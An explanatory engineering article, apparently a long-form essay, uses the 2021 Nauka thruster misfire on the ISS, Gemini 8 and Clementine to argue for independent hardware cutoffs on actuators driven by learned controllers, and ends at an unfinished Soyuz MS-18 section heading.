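# The Nauka thruster runaway and the case for independent hardware cutoffs on AI-controlled actuators

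## Controllers, actuators and ways to stop them

Actuators, such as motors, brakes and the valves that feed rocket thrusters, turn commands into physical effects. A controller is the computer and program that determine what an actuator does. Engineers normally want the link between the two to be fast and dependable, because a brake, for example, works badly if it responds late. But a dependable link also carries wrong commands, so people need another way to stop the actuator when the controller sends one.

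On 29 July 2021 the Russian module Nauka, already docked to the International Space Station, fired its thrusters and rotated the station about one and a half turns. Mission control had no way to switch the thrusters off. The same problem can arise in any computer-controlled machine, including robots and vehicles whose controllers are trained with machine learning.

### From sensor to thrust

Take a spacecraft that has to keep its antenna on Earth. Keeping a craft pointed in the intended direction is attitude control, and it starts with sensors: a gyroscope measures how fast the craft is turning, and a star camera measures where it points. The controller compares the measurement with the direction it should have. A common rule, cut down to a single axis, is

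u = −k₁θ − k₂ω

where θ is the pointing error, ω is the rate of turn, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that engineers choose. If u is large enough in either direction, the controller picks a thruster that pushes that way. On NASA's retired Space Shuttle there were 44 small jets to pick from. Each pointed in one fixed direction, as the *Reaction Control System Training Manual* explains, so turning the craft meant choosing which jets to fire and in what combination.

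The controller's output signal is too weak to move a valve, so a power circuit called a valve driver responds to it by switching a larger current into the valve's coil. The current opens the thruster valve, propellant flows into the chamber, and the exhaust pushes the craft. On the Shuttle, the computers sent commands through relay devices to electronics boxes called Reaction Jet Drivers. Mobility Engineering's *Thrust in Space* describes the valve's job as responding reliably to the guidance system, firing when needed and for as long as needed, but nothing in the valve tests whether the command makes sense.

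A wrong command to a thruster can turn a spacecraft through a large angle within seconds. A thruster that pushes with force F at a distance r from the centre of mass gives the craft an angular acceleration α = Fr/I, where I is the moment of inertia, the craft's resistance to turning. With invented but plausible figures (100 newtons, 5 metres, 50,000 kg m²), α is 0.01 radians per second squared. If the valve stays open, the rate of turn grows in proportion to time and the angle grows with its square, so the craft has turned 29 degrees after 10 seconds and 115 degrees after 20. Closing the valve at that point ends the acceleration, but the craft keeps turning at about 11 degrees per second until something pushes the other way.

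### Five places to break the chain

The mildest intervention is a software stop command, a message telling the controller to stop. It needs a working radio link or keyboard, a running processor, a program that still reads and acts on its messages, and a working driver and valve. NASA's *SWE-134*, a design rule for safety-critical software, requires that when software terminates a function, it ends in a known safe state. It also requires at least two independent operator actions to override a software function, which guards against accidental overrides but slows the operator slightly in an emergency. A software stop can fail when the software itself is at fault. Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* notes that a thruster timeout, which limits how long a thruster may fire, hangs when the program hangs if it is part of that program.

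A watchdog timer avoids that problem by resetting or stopping a system unless the running program keeps restarting the timer. If the software fails to clear the timer within a set interval, Tech Briefs explains, the timer reboots the microcontroller and the software starts again from a known point. This works because the counter is in hardware and keeps counting down after the software has failed, according to NI's *Using Watchdog Hardware to Recover from Embedded Software Failures*. The protection still depends on the counter and its reset line working, somebody having switched the timer on, and the rebooted program starting with the valves shut. Early watchdogs were separate chips beside the processor, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*. Designers can also build a watchdog into the processor, but it then shares more parts with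 the processor it is supposed to reset.

A basic watchdog detects only a program that fails to restart its timer on schedule, so it misses one that keeps running normally but computes the wrong answer. This matters a good deal for neural networks, which typically take the same number of steps to produce a terrible command as a good one.

Further along the chain, an operator or a separate device can cut the power to the valve driver. This shuts the valve whatever condition the controller is in, as long as the switch, the line that commands it (which should not run through the controller) and the valve's closing mechanism all work. NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019) requires thruster valves that return to the closed position when no opening signal is present, with more force than closing needs.

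Bad wiring can make a power cutoff fail. NASA's *Standard for the Control of Catastrophic Hazards in Human-Rated Spacecraft Propulsion Systems* (2026) calls for two independently controlled switches in series on propulsion parts that could cause a catastrophe if they came on by accident. It forbids putting both on the return side, the wire that leads from the valve back to the power source, because the valve's coil would then always be connected to the supply, and a single short to the spacecraft's metal frame could complete the circuit around both switches.

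Current can also reach an actuator from an unrelated circuit. For years, NASA turned off the Shuttle's thrusters while it was docked to a station, but *Shuttle Fix Aimed at Reducing Risk to Space Station*, a Space.com article, reports that safety studies found this could not guarantee that no jet would fire. Defective wiring in the same bundles as the lines to the Reaction Jet Drivers could fire a jet. A study for NASA described the worst case, in which a 28-volt heater circuit shorts to the neighbouring jet wire and supplies enough current to open the valves without any command.

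An isolation valve sits upstream, between the propellant tank and the thruster valve. Closing it cuts off propellant to the thruster even if the thruster valve has jammed open, a fault no electrical switch can fix. This works only if the isolation valve can still move and the fault has left a path for its command and current intact. A latching valve, such as the ones in Moog's *Spacecraft Propulsion Components*, stays in its last commanded position, so one that is open when power fails will not close. After the valve closes, propellant already past it can still burn, so thrust falls gradually. NASA's 2019 document calls for at least two mechanically independent flow control devices in series, one of them isolating the tank, and three for systems that run on a single propellant.

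Closing the isolation valve also creates risks. The valve may fail to reopen later in the mission, and liquid trapped between closed valves can warm, expand and rupture the line unless the designers included pressure relief. To balance these risks against leakage, NASA's 2026 standard requires three mechanical barriers to propellant release between loading and activation of the system, but accepts two once the system is active and the craft is docked.

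If nothing else stops the thruster, it stops when the tank runs dry. The main advantage of this stop is that it needs no working equipment. At an exhaust speed of 2,800 metres per second, the 100-newton thruster above burns about 0.036 kilograms a second, so 300 kilograms would last two hours and twenty minutes. By the same simple arithmetic, the craft would then be spinning at 800 revolutions a minute, and it would have broken up long before reaching that speed. A craft that survived until the tank was empty would have no fuel left for steering.

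Every way of stopping a thruster, other than letting the tank run empty, also depends on a person or system noticing the fault in time. NASA's 2026 standard calls for tests showing that a craft can detect, isolate and recover from each potentially catastrophic propulsion failure before it causes harm. It also calls for at least three sensor readings within the shortest firing a thruster can perform, so that even a brief uncommanded firing shows up. According to the Space.com article, an unexpected Shuttle firing of 1.5 seconds or longer counts as a threat to the station. Nobody on the ground can read a screen, decide and send a command that quickly, which is probably the plainest argument for making some stops automatic.

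The open power switch and the closed isolation valve are both inhibits, meaning physical breaks between an energy source and a hazardous function. Under NASA's 2019 glossary, inhibits are independent only if no single credible failure, event or environment removes more than one of them. An independent cutoff is a device that can stop an actuator without depending on its controller, and that shares as few parts and assumptions with the controller as possible. A relay that opens only on the controller's command is an inhibit but not an independent cutoff.

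### How a cutoff can go wrong

A cutoff helps only if it leaves the system in a safe state, meaning a condition that people can put it in, and leave it in, without serious harm. A kettle is safe when it is off. A car in the middle lane of a motorway has no safe state that a single switch can reach, since cutting the engine leaves it rolling among traffic. The 2019 glossary distinguishes functions that cause a hazard when they happen at the wrong time from functions that can cause a catastrophe when they fail to happen. Firing a thruster may be either, depending on the situation. Shut valves suit a docked craft fairly well, but they may be the worst possible setting for one that needs to back away from a collision.

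A false trip occurs when a cutoff acts but should not have, as when a thunderstorm trips a household circuit breaker with nothing wrong in the house and the freezer thaws. A missed trip occurs when a cutoff fails to act when it should, as when an oversized fuse stays intact while a lamp cord smoulders. Designers can often reduce one type of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other. Even a low false-alarm rate can stop a machine often. A cutoff that checks its sensor ten times a second makes about 315 million checks a year, so one false alarm per million checks would stop the machine nearly every day. The wrong protective action can also be as hazardous as the fault it was meant to handle, according to NASA's 2026 standard.

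A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several supposedly separate protections. For example, two alarm clocks on the same power strip both fail when the power goes out. Suppose each of two cutoffs fails once in a thousand demands. If the failures are unrelated, both cutoffs fail together once in a million demands. If 5 percent of the failures come from a cause that strikes both, they fail together about once in 20,000 demands, some fifty times as often. A second copy of the same device therefore helps against wear and chance failures, but does very little about a design mistake that both copies contain. Under the 2026 standard, instruments that control a catastrophic hazard should be redundant and ideally dissimilar.

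### Why a learned controller is harder to read

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, usually of a neural network, rather than from rules that engineers wrote. In a rule-based program, a reader can find the line that fires thruster 3 when the rate of turn passes half a degree per second, work out what happens just below that rate, and change the line. A typical neural network has no such line. Each of its inner layers takes a list of numbers x, computes max(0, Wx + b), and passes the result on. Over many trials, training adjusts the entries of W and b toward values that score well. A small network for attitude control might have six inputs (three angles and three rates), two layers of 64 units and twelve outputs for twelve thrusters, which makes 5,388 entries. An engineer can read them all and still not know what the craft will do. The code that multiplies them is short,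 and it would be the same whether the network steered well or badly.

Testing does not close the gap either. If each of the six inputs can take 4,096 values, there are about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take some 150 million years. A rule-based program has just as many possible inputs, but its rules sort them into cases a person can reason through. A very large program with many interacting modes loses much of that advantage, and mathematicians can prove some things about small networks. The difference is therefore one of degree, though it is large for a big network.

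### The question and four answers

Should engineers pair a controller that nobody can fully check with a separate, simpler device that can stop what it drives? People can inspect and test a relay and a spring far more thoroughly than the neural network that controls the actuator. In its guidance on conventional software, NASA already advises engineers to consider other independent means of protection, including hardware and barriers, when they define a system's hazards. But the simpler device has to act at the right moment, and there has to be a safe state for it to reach. The same question applies to AI agents that work purely in software, where an "actuator" is any channel through which the agent changes the world, such as its permission to make payments.

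There are four main approaches to controller faults. One is an independent cutoff, a device that removes the actuator's power or fuel whatever the controller is doing. Another is runtime assurance, which monitors the main controller during operation and, before the machine crosses a safety limit, corrects its commands or replaces them with those of a simpler, verified backup controller. Some engineers prefer to avoid automatic stops, because a stop at the wrong moment can do more harm than the fault. Others would focus on assuring the learned controller itself, through testing, analysis and proof, until a cutoff would add little safety.

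## The Nauka thruster firing of 29 July 2021

Nauka (Russian for "science") is a laboratory module 13 metres long with a mass of about 20 tonnes. It had its own thrusters and flight computer because it flew to the station by itself, over eight days. About three hours after docking, the computer fired the thrusters as if the module were supposed to leave, and because the latches held, the whole station turned with it.

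### How the station normally holds its attitude

The station usually steers without burning propellant. Four large gyroscopes, heavy wheels spinning at 6,000 revolutions a minute, keep it steady, NASA flight director Zebulon Scoville explained in a New York Times interview republished by the NZ Herald. When motors tilt the axis of a spinning wheel, the wheel resists and pushes back on its mount. That force turns the station or cancels an outside disturbance.

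The gyroscopes can absorb only a limited amount of angular momentum. An outside torque τ acting for a time t delivers angular momentum L = τt, and the gyroscopes must absorb all of it to keep the station still. Drag from the thin air and the uneven pull of gravity deliver it slowly, while a thruster delivers it quickly. Once the gyroscopes' wheels have tilted as far as is useful, they are saturated, and any further torque turns the station.

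When a disturbance is too big for the American gyroscopes, thrusters on the Russian half of the station have to take over. Russian computers command these thrusters, according to *ISS Contingency Attitude Control Recovery Method for Loss of Automatic Thruster Control*, a NASA paper written after those computers failed in June 2007. The control centres in Houston and Moscow therefore both have to deal with the disturbance.

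### From docking to recovery

All times here are US Eastern Daylight Time, four hours behind UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 am | Nauka docks to the Earth-facing port of Zvezda, the Russian service module |
| 12:34 pm | First warning in Houston; Nauka's thrusters are firing |
| 12:42 pm | Loss of attitude control |
| about 12:50 pm | Nauka's thrusters stop (Scoville's estimate) |
| 1:29 pm | Controllers regain attitude control |
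| about 1:44 pm | Next pass over a Russian ground station |

Joel Montalbano, NASA's station programme manager, briefed reporters that afternoon, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Nauka Docks, But Bizarre Engine Firings Delay OFT-2 Launch* (2021) gives the 12:34, 12:42 and 1:29 times. Scoville put the first warning at 11:34 Houston time, which is 12:34 Eastern. The stopping time is the first warning plus his estimate of 15 minutes, and the last row adds the 70-minute wait that Moscow told him to expect.

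NASA's written statements give a later start time. According to NASA's *Space Station Stable After Earlier Unplanned MLM Thruster Firing* (2021), the flight control team noticed the firing at 12:45 pm, and NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2021) gives the same time as 11:45 am Central. The team must have noticed earlier, because the station had lost attitude control three minutes before that. Neither document explains the figure. It was probably a provisional time from the first hour that nobody corrected, since a NASA spokesman was already using it in the live commentary just after the recovery. Two NASA officials gave the start time as 12:34, which fits the rest of the sequence.

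The later figure also led to an error by Odyssey (2021), the contractor that employed two of the attitude control specialists on duty. Odyssey put the event 2 hours and 16 minutes after docking because it subtracted a docking time in Eastern Time from a firing time in Central Time. The actual gap was 3 hours and 5 minutes.

Scoville was not on the roster that day and had come to watch from the viewing gallery. He agreed to take the rest of the shift because Gregory Whitney, the flight director who had run the docking, had meetings to attend. As Scoville took over, two messages about attitude control appeared on the warning board. He wondered at first whether the indication was false, then looked at the video monitors and saw ice and thruster firings outside.

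The messages described the station's motion but gave no cause for it. James Oberg, a retired engineer who spent more than 20 years in NASA's mission control, stressed this in *Space Station Incident Demands Independent Investigation* (2021), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that the station was over Indonesia, far from any Russian ground station, so nobody knew a thruster was firing until NASA detected the station drifting. The firing may therefore have begun somewhat before 12:34.

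### Why nobody could switch the thrusters off

Moscow had configured Nauka to take direct commands only from ground stations in Russia. The station could not relay them, because the module had just docked and controllers had not yet set up a command path through the station's own systems. Scoville explained this on Twitter the next day, in posts that SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021) reproduced, and drew the obvious conclusion: "So, no way to stop MLM." (MLM, for Multipurpose Laboratory Module, is Nauka's other name.)

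A spacecraft in low orbit is in range of any one ground station for only a few minutes per pass. The Soviet Union covered the gaps with tracking ships and relay satellites called Luch, but Russia had long since scrapped them, and replacements had been slow to arrive, according to Oberg. Most of Nauka's manoeuvres on the way to the station began outside the range of ground stations, with no data coming down, as Sumarokov (2023), one of the manufacturer's engineers, notes in *Управление движением многоцелевого лабораторного модуля с помощью двигательной установки*, a paper on steering the module with its thrusters.

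For eight days that arrangement mainly put Nauka at risk. After docking, a wrong command could also harm seven people and a station of about 420 tonnes, but commands still reached the module by the same path as in free flight. Wccftech's *Astronauts Receive Small Scare As Space Station Accidentally Loses Orientation* reports that the firing began while the module was being integrated with the station's computers. The link was working by the next day, according to Solovyov, the flight director of the station's Russian segment. So for at least three hours, the latches held the module firmly while its thrusters could still fire and the station had no link to its computer.

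The crew could not reach the module's equipment by hand either, so only running out of propellant could stop the thrusters. NASA had listed a preliminary entry into the module among that day's planned activities, but two cosmonauts were still preparing to open the hatch when the thrusters fired.

### Pushing back

Scoville declared a spacecraft emergency, his first in seven years as a flight director and, according to Oberg, the first in the station's lifetime. The declaration gave the station top priority on NASA's communications network and brought in extra antennas in the United States. Two days before the docking, NASA had asked its Flight Dynamics Facility to stand by in case of trouble, according to the agency's *Multipurpose Logistics Module (MLM) Emergency*. The turning station still could not keep its antennas on target, and contact dropped out twice, once for four minutes and once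 for seven.

Ground controllers stowed and locked the solar arrays, and the astronauts locked the radiators, the large panels that shed the station's heat. Rotation strains these parts of the station most. Thruster firings strain them too, so the station has to be in certain configurations before its own thrusters can fire safely. Odyssey credits its two employees with leading the team through that change.

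Zvezda's thrusters then fired against Nauka's. When they looked too weak, a docked Progress cargo ship joined in.

Accounts disagree about who or what ordered the response. *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire* (Bartels, 2021) reports that the station detected the drift and automatically ordered Zvezda to fire. Oberg also thinks the response was mostly automatic. The New York Times reports that the crew fired Zvezda's thrusters, while Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* (2021) reports that Houston passed control to Moscow, which then used Zvezda. These accounts could each describe part of one sequence. Without a command log, though, the recovery is poor evidence for the merits of either automatic protection or human judgement.

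The contest was uneven because of leverage. A thruster's turning effect grows with its distance from the centre of mass, so a weaker thruster far out can turn the station more than a stronger one close in. Nauka is attached to the underside of the station near the rear. When its thrusters fired to move it away, they pulled the rear down and pitched the front up, which Scoville likened to a back flip. He said "the ISS brought a knife to a gun fight". The Progress was on the opposite, space-facing side, where its thrusters had more force and a longer arm. Nauka's leverage was also part of its purpose, because the module was meant to control the station's roll later, as collectSPACE (2021) explained.

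Public sources do not establish which of Nauka's engines fired. Sumarokov lists 42: 16 thrusters of 13 newtons for fine pointing, 24 of 392 newtons for turning and moving sideways, and two main engines of 4,090 newtons. A rough calculation can narrow the choice by treating the station as a uniform bar of 420 tonnes, 50 metres long, with a moment of inertia of about 88 million kg m². If nothing opposed it, one 392-newton thruster pushing 20 metres from the centre would bring the station to 0.56 degrees a second, the highest rate Scoville reported, in under two minutes. A 13-newton thruster would need most of an hour, and a main engine about ten seconds. The 392-newton thrusters, firing in bursts or against resistance from Zvezda, best fit a disturbance of about 15 minutes. Oberg's account is compatible with this, since he describes the module using an attitude thruster to line itself up before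 a main engine burn.

### From 45 degrees to 540

At 0.56 degrees a second, the station would complete a full turn in under eleven minutes. This is roughly nine times as fast as it normally turns to keep the same side towards the Earth, but too slow for the people inside to feel. Fifty metres from the centre of the turn, the outward pull would have been about one two-thousandth of normal gravity. The crew reported no shaking but saw flakes drifting past the windows, which Montalbano attributed to the thruster jets.

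NASA first announced that the station had tilted by 45 degrees. *Russia blames space station lab incident on software failure*, an Associated Press report (Litvinova, 2021), also says that the agency insisted the station "was never spinning". Scoville contradicted this on Twitter within a day and told the New York Times that the station had turned about 540 degrees, or one and a half revolutions, and stopped upside down. It then made a half turn the other way to return to its original orientation.

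NASA confirmed his figures on 2 August. *Space station situation with Russian module misfire more serious than stated* (Gohd, 2021) reports a NASA representative's explanation that the 45-degree figure came from the guidance officer in the first minutes and that later analysis had replaced it. The next day NASA added publicly that the station had been 45 degrees off when controllers discussed the loss of control with the crew, while the thrusters were still firing. The original figure was therefore a real measurement that became wrong almost at once, but NASA kept repeating it for days.

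Oberg describes the station's motion as a simple rotation about one axis, but amateurs' plots of its public data misleadingly showed violent swings in several directions. Both Scoville and Oberg blamed gimbal lock. Engineers often describe attitude with three angles, pitch, yaw and roll. When pitch reaches 90 degrees, yaw and roll describe the same rotation, so their values can jump even though the craft is moving smoothly.

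The corrected figures also help check other claims. At no more than 0.56 degrees a second, the station needed at least 21 minutes to turn 540 degrees one way and 180 back. collectSPACE reported that controllers regained attitude control after about 20 minutes, which is too short for the whole manoeuvre, while NASA's figure of 47 minutes is more than long enough. The first 540 degrees alone took at least 16 minutes, so if Nauka's thrusters stopped after 15, the station was still turning when they did. This fits Scoville's account that controllers found it easier to halt the motion after the thrusters had stopped.

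### Why the thrusters stopped

Scoville said that Nauka's thrusters "petered out" after about 15 minutes and that he did not know why. Odyssey reports that they fired for about 20 minutes. Wccftech reports that a NASA commentator confirmed about an hour after the firing began that the thrusters had stopped, but they could have stopped long before he announced it.

The usual explanation is that the module ran out of propellant. Astronomy and Smithsonian Magazine's *What's Going on With Russia's Space Program?* state this as fact, and Space Today carried a report that Nauka had exhausted its "primary fuel supply". Oberg writes only that this was probably the reason, and none of the four sources cites a tank reading.

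Judging by the amounts involved, Nauka could well have run out of fuel. At an exhaust speed of 2,800 metres per second, a 392-newton thruster burns about 0.14 kilograms a second, or some 126 kilograms in 15 minutes of continuous firing. A ground simulation in Sumarokov's paper used 149 kilograms to fly around the station and dock. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a programming mistake on the way to the station had also wasted fuel and left Nauka with enough for only one docking attempt.

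The thrusters may instead have stopped because the control program finished a planned sequence, reached a time limit, or switched mode. After the station had recovered and come within range of Russian ground stations, controllers sent Nauka a command to disable its thrusters. The command would have been a sensible precaution even if the tanks were empty, but it is also consistent with propellant remaining. Nobody outside Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, can determine why the thrusters stopped without data from the tanks. It is fairly clear that no person stopped them, because the first chance to send a command came after the station was back under control.

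### Three accounts of the cause

Roscosmos published its first explanation on 30 July, in a statement by Vladimir Solovyov, designer general of RSC Energia, which built Nauka. He blamed a brief software failure, saying that "a direct command was mistakenly implemented" to fire the engines for withdrawal. His statement leaves unclear whether a program generated the command or the module carried out a stored or transmitted command at the wrong time.

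Later that day the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Rogozin, pointed to human error. In a radio interview that Litvinova quotes, he said there had been euphoria after the docking and everyone had relaxed. Perhaps, he said, an operator had not taken into account that the module's control system would keep adjusting itself in space, and three hours later it turned on the engines. If that is right, there may have been no software fault, because the program was doing what it should do in free flight and somebody had failed to take it out of that state.

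The following week Sergei Krikalev, who ran Roscosmos's crewed programmes, told Russian state television that a glitch had left the control system operating as if the module had not yet docked. The Moscow Times reported his remarks.

The three accounts can be combined: an operator omits a step after docking, so the program stays in free-flight mode and eventually commands a withdrawal. But the officials blamed different things, and the remedy depends on which of them is right. If the program misread a correct signal that the module had docked, programmers have to repair it. If it never received the signal, the procedure needs changing, and ideally the module should not depend on someone remembering the step. All three men worked for Roscosmos or its main contractor, two of them stressed different points on the same day, and Rogozin was openly guessing. None of them published data to support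 his version.

The accounts agree that the thrusters fired in response to a command. No Russian official described a mechanical fault, although Astronomy's phrase "stuck thruster" suggests a jammed valve. The difference matters for any cutoff because cutting the electrical power would not free a jammed valve.

Sumarokov's paper makes Krikalev's version easier to picture, although it covers only the free flight and leaves out abnormal situations. Five times a second, the program compared the module's attitude with the intended one and calculated which thrusters to fire. It used the small thrusters only when the module had been turning at less than 0.1 degrees a second for some time and was pointing within 1.2 degrees of its target. Otherwise it used the medium thrusters, which produced 392 newtons each. These free-flight rules suggest, but do not establish, what would have happened on 29 July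 if the program was still running after docking and began turning the module to a new heading. It would have fired the medium thrusters, and because the module was now attached to a station with twenty times its mass, each burst would have turned it far less than expected. The error would have stayed large, and the program would have kept firing.

The paper also describes a check that might have revealed that the module was docked. Soon after launch, the program briefly fired the 40 smaller thrusters, one or two at a time, and compared the resulting change in the module's rotation with the expected change. It barred 13 thrusters that seemed weak, possibly because bubbles in the lines had delayed the propellant, and controllers later cleared all of them. After docking, the same comparison would have made every thruster look weak, a strong sign that the module is attached to something heavy.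 But Sumarokov describes the check only as a test for thruster faults.

Nauka's flight computer had three independent channels. But if all three ran the same program with the same wrong assumption about docking, they would have produced the same wrong output, which is a common-cause failure.

Secondary accounts mention a Russian commission and a command from the ground, but no primary document appears to confirm either. NASASpaceflight's *Crewed missions, new modules, and orbital debris* (2021) reports that Nauka moved to a new software version, 7.01, on 12 November 2021, but does not connect the change to the firing. The new version may have been a repair or an ordinary update.

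### Damage and the call for an inquiry

The station seems to have come through intact. NASA declared it in good shape on 3 August, and Odyssey also reported no damage. Krikalev saw no sign of damage either, but he called the station "a rather delicate structure" and said specialists still had to work out how much stress the firing had put on the frames and drive motors of the solar panels. A part can survive an overload and still lose some of its remaining life, so specialists could not judge the stress from the lack of visible damage a week later.

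It is harder to judge how close the station came to something worse. NASA maintained that the crew was never in danger. Scoville told the New York Times the same, but he objected on Twitter that people living on a space station are always in some danger, and said there was "a little more" than usual that day. He also wrote that he had never been so happy to see all the solar arrays and radiators still attached. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, quoted in BGR's *Russia Blames Frightening ISS Nauka Incident On A Software Error*, said that losing attitude control can in principle break up the station, but he did not think it had come near structural damage this time.

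Oberg was more alarmed, writing that the station had come closer to disaster than at any time in its history, though he called the exact margin an open question. He mainly criticized the response. NASA had given out low early figures without warning that they were unverified, and both agencies seemed to him eager to forget the episode. He compared this with the complacency he had seen inside mission control before the Challenger accident of 1986, and argued that NASA was going easy on Russian hardware for diplomatic reasons. He wanted an independent commission backed by the White House.

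Some of this goes further than the evidence. The low figure looks more like a hasty first estimate than a cover-up, and NASA corrected it in public. Oberg also wrote that the Russian side had ruled out a formal investigation, but SpacePolicyOnline reported on the day of the firing that Russia was leading one. In August, Carreau's *NASA, Roscosmos To Assess Nauka Docking Incident* reported that the two agencies were assembling teams of experts to assess the firings. Oberg's article also contains slips, such as dating the launch of the station's first module to 1997 instead of 1998.

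His best point still holds despite all of that. He asked who at NASA had approved the docking of a module with powerful thrusters when nobody on the spot could quickly disarm them. Even without knowing how Nauka's software would fail, anyone planning the docking could have seen that for some hours the module would be attached and able to fire, with no quick way to disarm it. The planners either missed this or accepted it. An independent inquiry could have established which, and whether the same reasoning had been applied to other visiting craft. Less than three months later, the thrusters of a docked Soyuz also kept firing when they should have stopped.

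In its reply to Oberg, NASA said it was confident in its partnership with Roscosmos, noted that controllers had restored normal operations within an hour, and referred questions about Russian systems to Roscosmos. Neither agency appears to have published the expert teams' findings, a full assessment of the structure, or an explanation of why the module was allowed to dock without a way to disarm it.

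## Other spacecraft whose thrusters would not stop

Nauka is a poor test of any particular cutoff because the reason its thrusters stopped firing is unknown. Three other spacecraft are better tests. In 1966, the crew of Gemini 8 cut the power to a thruster that had stuck on. In 1994, the lunar probe Clementine's computer froze, and its thrusters fired until the tanks were empty. Eleven weeks after the Nauka firing, a Soyuz capsule attached to Nauka fired its thrusters and turned the station again, apparently stopping when the firing reached a preset limit.

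### Gemini 8: a short circuit beyond the controls

On 16 March 1966 Neil Armstrong and David Scott docked their Gemini capsule to an Agena, an uncrewed rocket stage used as a docking target. The joined craft flew steadily for 27 minutes and then began to roll and yaw. Armstrong stopped the motion with his hand controller, but it came back as soon as he let go. The crew were out of range of the ground stations and, according to NASA, first blamed the Agena. Scott switched its controls off and on without effect, so they undocked.

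Undocking made the motion worse because the fault was in the capsule. Its thruster 8, a 25-pound (110-newton) thruster used to turn the craft, was stuck on, and without the Agena's mass the same thrust turned the capsule much faster. About three minutes later it was spinning at roughly 300 degrees a second, or 50 revolutions a minute, according to NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report, Gemini VIII* (1966). At that rate, the outward pull one metre from the axis is nearly three times normal gravity.

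Armstrong and Scott then shut down the whole main thruster system by opening the circuit breakers that fed its valves. They switched to the re-entry thrusters, a separate set with its own propellant for steadying the capsule on the way home, and stopped the spin about seven minutes after opening the breakers. This used 75 percent of the re-entry fuel, according to NASA, and forced an early return. The flight, planned for three days, ended in the western Pacific after less than eleven hours.

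The fault was intermittent, which probably made it harder for the crew to diagnose. Thruster 8 first fired for five seconds, stopped for four, and came on again. Two minutes later its thrust dropped to about half a pound for nearly five minutes, although the telemetry still showed it as on. That is roughly the thrust engineers would expect if only one of the thruster's two propellant valves was open. Then full thrust returned. When the crew opened the breakers, almost 18 minutes after the first firing, the thruster had been at full thrust for at most 13 minutes.

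The crew's controls could not stop the thruster because of how it was wired. Gemini's control system fired a thruster by grounding the return side of its valve coils, so a short to the capsule's frame could also open the valves. NASA's 2026 propulsion standard guards against this weakness. The crew tried both the primary and backup valve drivers, which did the grounding, without success. NASA's investigators concluded that the short was in the coils or in the wiring between the coils and the drivers, but they could not narrow it down further.

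The current was now bypassing both the driver and the controller, so a second driver gave no protection, and a perfect controller would have given none either. A similar fault occurred after splashdown, when salt water shorted the drivers' outputs and fired the floating capsule's re-entry thrusters.

From Gemini 9, the next capsule, onward, NASA gave the main thrusters a separate power line that a single switch could disconnect, so that a crew could disable them all before the rotation built up. Gemini 8 already had breakers that cut the power, and they worked as soon as the crew opened them. But the crew had spent much of the 18 minutes working out which vehicle was at fault, and a faster switch does not identify the faulty vehicle. It probably still helps a little, because a crew that only suspects the thrusters can throw one switch and see whether the motion stops getting worse. A cutoff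 also does not stop a spin that has already started. Armstrong and Scott needed a second set of thrusters to recover, and a capsule with only a cutoff would have kept turning at 50 revolutions a minute.

### Clementine: a time-out that froze with its computer

Clementine was a cheap, quickly built probe that the US Department of Defense flew to test lightweight sensors. It mapped the Moon for 71 days in early 1994 and left lunar orbit on 3 May, bound for the asteroid Geographos. Four days later, the computer that handled its housekeeping froze and the probe's thrusters began to fire. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Clementine Mission* (1997) attributes the loss to a software error and records that the attitude-control propellant ran out. The firing left the probe spinning at about 80 revolutions a minute, too fast to return useful data from the asteroid, so the team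 cancelled the visit.

Accounts of the firing differ. NASA describes one thruster firing, while Ganssle (2000), in *Crash and Burn*, reports that the valves of four of the twelve attitude thrusters opened. Astronomy's *Feb. 19, 1994* reports that the firing lasted 11 minutes. In his later article on watchdog timers, Ganssle writes that controllers spent 20 minutes sending software resets that had no effect, and that a hardware reset then closed the valves with the tanks nearly dry. If both times are right, the propellant had effectively gone before the hardware reset, which revived the computer but came too late to save the mission.

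The designers had foreseen a runaway thruster, but their thruster time-out was software running on the computer that froze, so it stopped working too. The Aerospace Corporation, which investigates failures on US national security space missions, gives the same explanation. The processor also had a hardware watchdog timer, but according to Ganssle, the project did not use it, despite the lead software designer's objections. That left only the reset by radio, which required people on the ground to notice the problem and choose the right command.

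Leaving the watchdog off is hard to defend, because the computer had frozen before. Controllers had sent hardware resets to revive it about 16 times, by Ganssle's count. By May they knew that the software could hang and that a hardware reset would fix it, and a watchdog would have reset the computer automatically. However, none of the earlier freezes had emptied the tanks. The team also had only 22 months between approval and launch, and the National Research Council found that this short schedule had limited the development and testing of the software. According to The Aerospace Corporation, engineers had prepared software patches but had not sent them to the spacecraft.

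Assuming 11 minutes of steady firing emptied the tanks, a watchdog that reset the computer after ten seconds would have limited the loss to about 1.5 percent of that propellant, provided its reset closed the valves as the reset from the ground did. The software team wished they had used the watchdog, but noted that a simple one might not have caught this failure. The data from the probe had varied wildly before freezing, and a program in that state can sometimes keep restarting its watchdog timer by accident.

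The evidence for this is limited. The National Research Council's report covers the mission's management and science but, as Ganssle complained in 2000, not the root cause. Ganssle and The Aerospace Corporation agree that the time-out was implemented in software and stopped when the computer did, so that part is fairly certain. The claim that a hardware watchdog went unused rests on Ganssle's account.

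According to The Aerospace Corporation, Clementine's loss led the engineers of a later asteroid probe, the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous spacecraft (NEAR), to build the watchdog into the wiring. When NEAR's computer crashed, its thrusters fired thousands of times, but the watchdog cut off each firing instantly and the probe survived. The engineers do seem to have studied Clementine, because the references in NEAR's accident report include a memo called "How Clementine Really Failed and What NEAR Can Learn".

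*The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) attributes the accident to an acceleration limit that engineers had set too low, which aborted an engine burn, and to a command missing from the script that ran after the abort. Controllers lost contact with the spacecraft for 27 hours. It eventually steadied itself after using 29 kilograms of fuel, but the board could not fully explain why this took so long. The report's executive summary mentions neither a computer crash nor a watchdog, so the simple story of a lesson learned should be treated with some caution.

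Even if the tale is true, the 29 kilograms suggest a gap in this kind of protection. A timer that limits the length of each firing doesn't limit the number of firings. A controller could fire a thruster for half a second several thousand times and empty the tank without any firing exceeding the limit. Preventing that requires a limit on the total across all firings.

### Soyuz MS-18: a limit inside the capsule's own controls

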